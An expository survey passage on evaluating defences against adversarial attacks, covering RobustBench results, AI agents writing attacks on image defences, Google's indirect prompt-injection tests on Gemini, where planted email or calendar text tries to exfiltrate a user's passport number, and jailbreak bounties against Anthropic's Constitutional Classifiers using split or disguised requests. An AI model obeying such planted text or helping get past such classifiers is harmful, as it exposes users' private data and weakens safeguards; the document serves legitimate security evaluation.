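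| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Adversarial training with 50 million synthetic pictures, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic pictures, 2024 (ranked first) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Network designed for certification, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| ClusTR, a training method from 2020 | 91.03% | 0.00% |

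The top model's clean accuracy is about one percentage point lower than the undefended network's. Attacks still fool it on about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly without an attack. ClusTR does no better under attack than the undefended network, and three other published defences on the list have less than 2% accuracy under attack. For the certified network, the accuracy measured with AutoAttack is 0.4 points above the 32.24% that the network's designers can prove, so a stronger attack could lower it by no more than that.

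### When AutoAttack overestimates robustness

AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. RobustBench's organisers added this warning after testing k-winners-take-all, whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, but Square had improved on the gradient attacks by more than ten points, which suggested that the gradient was masked. Running Square from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%.

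Three other entries on the leaderboard add a component to an adversarially trained model. Two use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's features, and the third uses a block based on differential equations. Testers attacked the MeanSparse models with BPDA, and the third with adversarial images transferred from the model it was built on.

| Extra component | Original model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, adapted attack |
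|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but each model did worse under the adapted attacks than the one it was built on. RobustBench marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the differential-equation block but not for either MeanSparse model, so the automatic warning misses some of these cases.

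### Different versions of the same attack

Even a good attack can fail if a software library implements it badly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, which compared 102 gradient attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Every attack had the same limit on how often it could run the model or compute a gradient.

For each network, an attack's optimality score compares two curves of accuracy against the size of the allowed change. One curve shows the accuracy under that attack, and the other shows the lowest accuracy that any tested attack achieved at each size. The score is 100% if the curves match, and falls as the area between them grows. Because the score compares attacks only with one another, an attack could reach 100% and still miss adversarial examples that all of them missed.

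The self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent that AutoAttack uses was among the best attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and only 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed or mishandled labels. A paper that names its attack but not the code it used therefore omits a detail that can greatly change the result.

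### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

After breaking thirteen defences in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and each attack needed tuning to its target. RobustBench's organisers partly agree, since they exclude defences that need specially designed attacks.

An AI agent, however, could read a defence's code and write an attack for it, as a researcher would. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could do this. From 612,495 preprints spanning ten years, they selected 211 papers that proposed distinct image defences and came with code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a course for people learning to break them.

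In Carlini and colleagues' test, an agent receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures. They counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures fell below half its clean accuracy. General-purpose coding agents broke none, so the researchers built a specialised agent that worked in four stages. The table shows for how many of the 51 real defences each model completed each stage.

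| Model | Ran the defence as a single function | Obtained a gradient | One-step attack worked | Many-step attack worked | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

Returning the pictures unchanged would have left 85.8%. The best model broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or about 21%. It broke 13 of the 24 simplified ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, or 75%. (The paper gives two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real defences, six and nine.)

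Much of the difficulty came from ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. But when a defence masked its gradient and the many-step attack failed, the best model never found the right remedy. Working out such a remedy is the main task in an adaptive attack, so these results supported the 2020 claim at the time.

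A perfect score is probably impossible on this benchmark because it includes some adversarially trained models, and no attack can count as breaking a model whose true robust accuracy is more than half its clean accuracy. *Claudini* (2026) still cites 21% and 75% as the best results, but those scores date from March 2025. AI models have improved so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026.

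*Claudini* also reports that AI agents have now devised attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 published ones, mostly by recombining ideas from them.

The 2020 claim still holds for fixed attacks, which are run the same way against every defence. AutoAttack, the best-known example, overestimated the robustness of both MeanSparse models without giving a warning. The claim no longer holds if it means that only people can adapt an attack. The automated attackers of Nasr and colleagues adapted to most of the language-model defences they were tested on, although people chose the scoring rules and described the defences to them. We don't yet know what share of image defences a current agent could break without help.

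When an agent fails to break a defence, the designer still has to check whether the agent was good enough. Zimmermann and colleagues' test works with any kind of attack, so a designer could plant a weakness in a version of the defence and see whether the agent finds it. The designer would have to keep the picture that exploits it out of the files the agent can read, or the agent could pass the test without searching.

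## Deployed systems and the objection that real attackers see less

A designer who runs AutoAttack or plants a weakness in a classifier has the model's weights, but most people who attack commercial products don't. The company can also slow them down or ban them after a few attempts. Some researchers and security engineers therefore argue that white-box tests measure protection against a kind of attacker that rarely exists in practice.

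### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that researchers attack isolated models while real attackers face whole systems. Their group included engineers from Meta and two security companies, and they describe how Facebook stops spam in four stages:

1. Automation: Facebook blocks actions that seem to come from a program, which stops attackers who send many queries quickly.
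2. Access: it looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. Activity: it looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
4. Application: classifiers check the post itself, for example for nudity.

Most published attacks on such classifiers target only the fourth stage. A spammer whom Facebook blocks usually can't tell which stage was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. An attacker who compares the answers to many similar queries would learn little from such a system.

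Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in deployed systems. In August 2022, searches of a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In one month the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, and they looked through about half of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or left out the company's name. These tricks don't require gradients, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

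This sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because it contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. A very successful adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so nobody would have reviewed it. It is also hard to tell from a finished page how an attacker made it. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

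The objection is especially strong for systems that outsiders can't query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises it for systems that detect network intrusions. Attackers can't see these systems' gradients, and many of the measurements the systems use depend on one another, which makes them hard to change freely. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

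### More knowledge but less freedom

The usual white-box test also places limits on attackers that they don't face in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would need changes too small to notice, and found none. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. People who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright detectors by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers will put up with the altered picture.

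Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its perturbation budget. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit, leaving the digit readable. The classifier made a mistake after a median of six queries, and the attack used neither its weights nor its training data. The lines exceeded the budget, so the result doesn't refute the designers' claim, but it does show that an attacker who knows much less than a white-box tester can sometimes do more damage.

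A defence can even increase the number of mistakes if attacks are rare, because many defended models do worse on ordinary inputs. Suppose that a share *q* of all inputs comes from attackers. If the defence lowers clean accuracy by *d* and raises accuracy under attack by *r*, it reduces the total number of mistakes only when

$$q > \frac{d}{d + r}$$

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 figures, the top-ranked model is 1.10 points less accurate than an undefended model on clean pictures and 73.71 points more accurate under attack, so it is worth using if attackers supply more than about 1.5% of the pictures. The threshold is about 15% for the 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues, and 7.1% in a comparison of other models that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce.

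The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, which would be wrong for a car that misses a stop sign. The robust accuracies also come from white-box attacks. Against weaker attackers, an undefended model would classify more pictures correctly, so the defence would help less and the threshold would usually be higher.

### Who can get white-box access

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably study attackers with perfect knowledge. They mainly argue that companies have limited money and should spend it on defending against likely attacks. The likelihood of a white-box attack depends on the product.

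White-box results apply directly to open models and to products that use them unchanged. They also matter for models that run on a customer's device. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of phone apps that use machine learning, in which 41% of the apps did not protect their models at all.

Apruzzese and colleagues point out that every system is open to its developers. Even if a company keeps its model on its own servers, an employee could misuse that access, or an intruder could copy the weights. Such attacks may be unlikely, but they matter for a product whose failure would do great harm, such as a chatbot that could help someone make a weapon.

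Transfer attacks are the main concern for products built on lightly modified open models, as Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggested. The concern is weaker for a proprietary model that isn't closely related to any public model.

Owners of products that rely on a fixed secret and return detailed scores have to consider what an attacker can learn from queries. Carlini recovered AI-Guardian's secret mask with 785 queries. An attacker who lacks gradients can also search at random, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers this option for malware files.

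Bans and query limits help most when the attacker can't practise elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban someone the first time they try to upload a pornographic picture, so it may be reasonable to assume that such an attacker can make few queries. But someone planning a prompt injection can open an ordinary account with the same assistant, practise on their own emails and send the victim only the finished text. Detectors that look for series of similar queries may catch this practice, but the ones Feng and colleagues tested failed once attackers adapted.

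Attackers' current methods also depend on current defences. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when detectors already miss many attacks that are more common. That is a good reason to deal with the common attacks first. But once a company has stopped them, attackers have more reason to adopt better methods, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next.

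### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind's researchers tested Gemini against attackers who had no access to its weights or gradients. In the tests described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the attacker plants text in an email or calendar invitation to try to make Gemini send out private information from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so the researchers developed each attack on invented conversations and tested it on 500 others.

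They used three automated attacks. TAP uses only Gemini's responses. Actor-Critic and Beam Search also use the probability Gemini assigns to the attacker's desired response. Beam Search adds random tokens to the planted text and keeps those that raise this probability, while the other two produce ordinary language.

In every scenario, at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. TAP's success rate was close to 100% in nearly all scenarios, usually within a few thousand queries. The researchers estimated that developing a highly successful attack costs less than $10.

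Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The researchers first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, with passport numbers as the target:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
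|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Responses only | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Responses and probabilities | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Responses and probabilities | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training helped, especially against Beam Search and in the email scenario. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that used the email tool but not the calendar tool. But the 18% from the old attacks was far below the 94.6% that TAP reached in the calendar scenario. The researchers write that without adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

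TAP, the attack with the least access, did best in every column. Hiding Gemini's probabilities would not have stopped it, and a tester who relied on Beam Search because it used more inside information would have reported a 0% success rate for the calendar. The objection that real attackers see less is therefore weak here.

Adapting attacks to a defence didn't always make them stronger. The researchers tried the three attacks against eight defences added to Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack did at least as well as one developed without the defence, but in the other eight it did worse. They suspect a fault similar to gradient masking, so a tester should run both adapted and unadapted attacks.

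One added defence did well. It puts a warning after the untrusted text that tells Gemini not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, this cut the adapted TAP attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning may also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to. Nasr and colleagues later got past other defensive prompts on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 95% of the time, so a stronger attack might succeed more often than 6.2%.

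All these results are for the model itself. The public product has further safeguards, and the researchers didn't simulate rate limits or monitoring. The success rates would be lower in practice, but the tests can't show by how much.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests cover more of the system, and the defence does better in them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which separate models screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field and so could help a novice through a long process.

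The company invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To count, an answer had to contain at least half as much of the expected detail as one from an undefended model. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks, nobody had obtained acceptable answers to all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the undefended model gave, nobody obtained answers to more than six.

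In one report that at first seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, the classifier had flagged the answers, but an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' argument for testing whole systems, since testing the classifier alone would have missed the error.

The early version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later one raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the protected chatbot refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. These figures don't come from the version that people attacked for 3,000 hours, so the human result doesn't apply to the version with the small increase in refusals.

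*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks by paid testers. Testers got past the older design by splitting up a request or disguising the answer, so that nothing either classifier checked was clearly harmful. The newer designs evaluate each answer together with the request that led to it. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions.

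| Design | Queries | Serious jailbreaks | Queries per serious jailbreak | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Request and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| The same, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |

The second design appears twice as hard to break as the first, but the counts are small. Testers found 15 serious jailbreaks across the two designs and sent about a quarter of their queries to the second. If the designs were equally robust and every query had the same chance of success, the second would still have two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks about 25% of the time. The third design isn't strictly comparable because Anthropic had changed the questions and the payments.

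A success rate per query can also make an attack seem less likely than it is, since an attacker needs only one success and can then reuse it. The time needed to find a jailbreak is easier to interpret. The four jailbreaks that got the first design to answer all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one that did so for the second took 100 hours, by the testers' own estimates. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third design, but only with substantial effort.

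The final system adds classifiers that use the chatbot's internal activity. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no jailbreak got the chatbot to answer all eight questions. Some jailbreaks make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. Two that disguised requests and answers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

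These are good results for a language-model defence, obtained against people who were free to adapt their attacks. They are evidence about attackers who can use the chatbot but have no access to its weights, and they don't show what someone with a copy of the classifiers could do. Anthropic also ran the programme itself, and Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their description to protect the system.

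### Public contests

In public contests, people with no stake in a defence attack it, though organisers don't always record how hard the attackers tried. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They saw only the probability each detector gave. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

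The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but they were two specialists who finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The number of days exaggerates the winners' effort, because they had waited to see how others did. The fourth team probably automated its queries and needed little human work. A designer who reports only the number of queries can therefore leave out most of what an attack requires.

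The security company Gray Swan launched a larger contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. According to Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, entrants in its first contest in 2024 broke some open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but skilled entrants could usually do it within about a day.

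Kahn writes that developers have since made their models much more robust. Attacks on agents also take more technical skill to set up, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are now able and willing to try. If entrants succeed less often than in 2024, the smaller pool of attackers could be part of the reason. Every model in the public contest has its safeguards on, so the results can't measure how much those safeguards add. Gray Swan sometimes removes them in private contests, where vetted entrants sign confidentiality agreements.

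### Thousands of copies of one attack

Companies often describe their testing by the number of attacks they found or stopped. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November 2026 finding that suggests this number can mislead. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. They trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

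| Tool | Tasks in which it succeeded | Successful attacks collected | Highest success of a new attack after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. The researchers think this is at least partly because each tool kept reusing a trick once it had found one that worked. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's designers had reported that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

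The final test had only 40 tasks, so the difference is 19 successes against 11. The researchers had also chosen tasks in which simple attacks worked on the undefended model, which makes both rates higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The same pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons. These results are reasonable evidence that a larger collection isn't always better, but they don't show how much of the difference came from repetition.

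The researchers also built a tool, PIPETTE, that sorts attacks by technique and gives an extra reward for a new technique. They trained agents on its attacks and taught them to check whether each action served the user's request. Existing attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

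Repetition affects tests as well as training. If 7,000 attacks use the same three techniques, a defence that stops them all has passed closer to three tests than 7,000. Human contests can have this problem too, and the 2025 contest run by Nasr and colleagues did. Readers would learn more from a count of distinct techniques, although someone has to decide when two techniques are different.

### When a black-box test is enough

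Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the right test depends on the purpose. A spam filter whose attackers can't reach the model needs a very different evaluation from a study of how badly a self-driving car's vision could fail. A black-box test can be a fair test of a product like the spam filter, under these conditions:

1. The designers claim protection only for the access they tested. They state what the attacker can send to each part of the system, what comes back and how many queries the system allows.
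2. The testers design their attacks for the defence and know everything about it except replaceable secrets that queries can't reveal.
3. The designers report the effort, including queries, hours, money and the testers' skills.
4. They run the same kinds of attack on the undefended system, so that readers can tell whether the attackers were any good.

The first condition rules out a common mistake, which is to test a hosted classifier this way, publish its weights later, and still rely on the result. The second rules out most tests with stored attacks, including the one that found an 18% success rate against Gemini 2.5.

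Google's adaptive tests of Gemini come close to meeting all four conditions, but only for the model without its other safeguards. Anthropic's reports give unusually full figures for effort and use an undefended model to judge the answers. They are weakest on the second condition, because an attacker may eventually learn the details that Anthropic withheld.

Official terms don't fit this kind of test well, because NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box, but these testers can only send queries. The label "black-box" alone could describe a demanding test by informed attackers or an easy one by attackers who knew nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the "box" terms and stating the attacker's knowledge and access separately for each component. In the papers they reviewed, "grey-box" in one described almost the same attacker as "white-box" in another.
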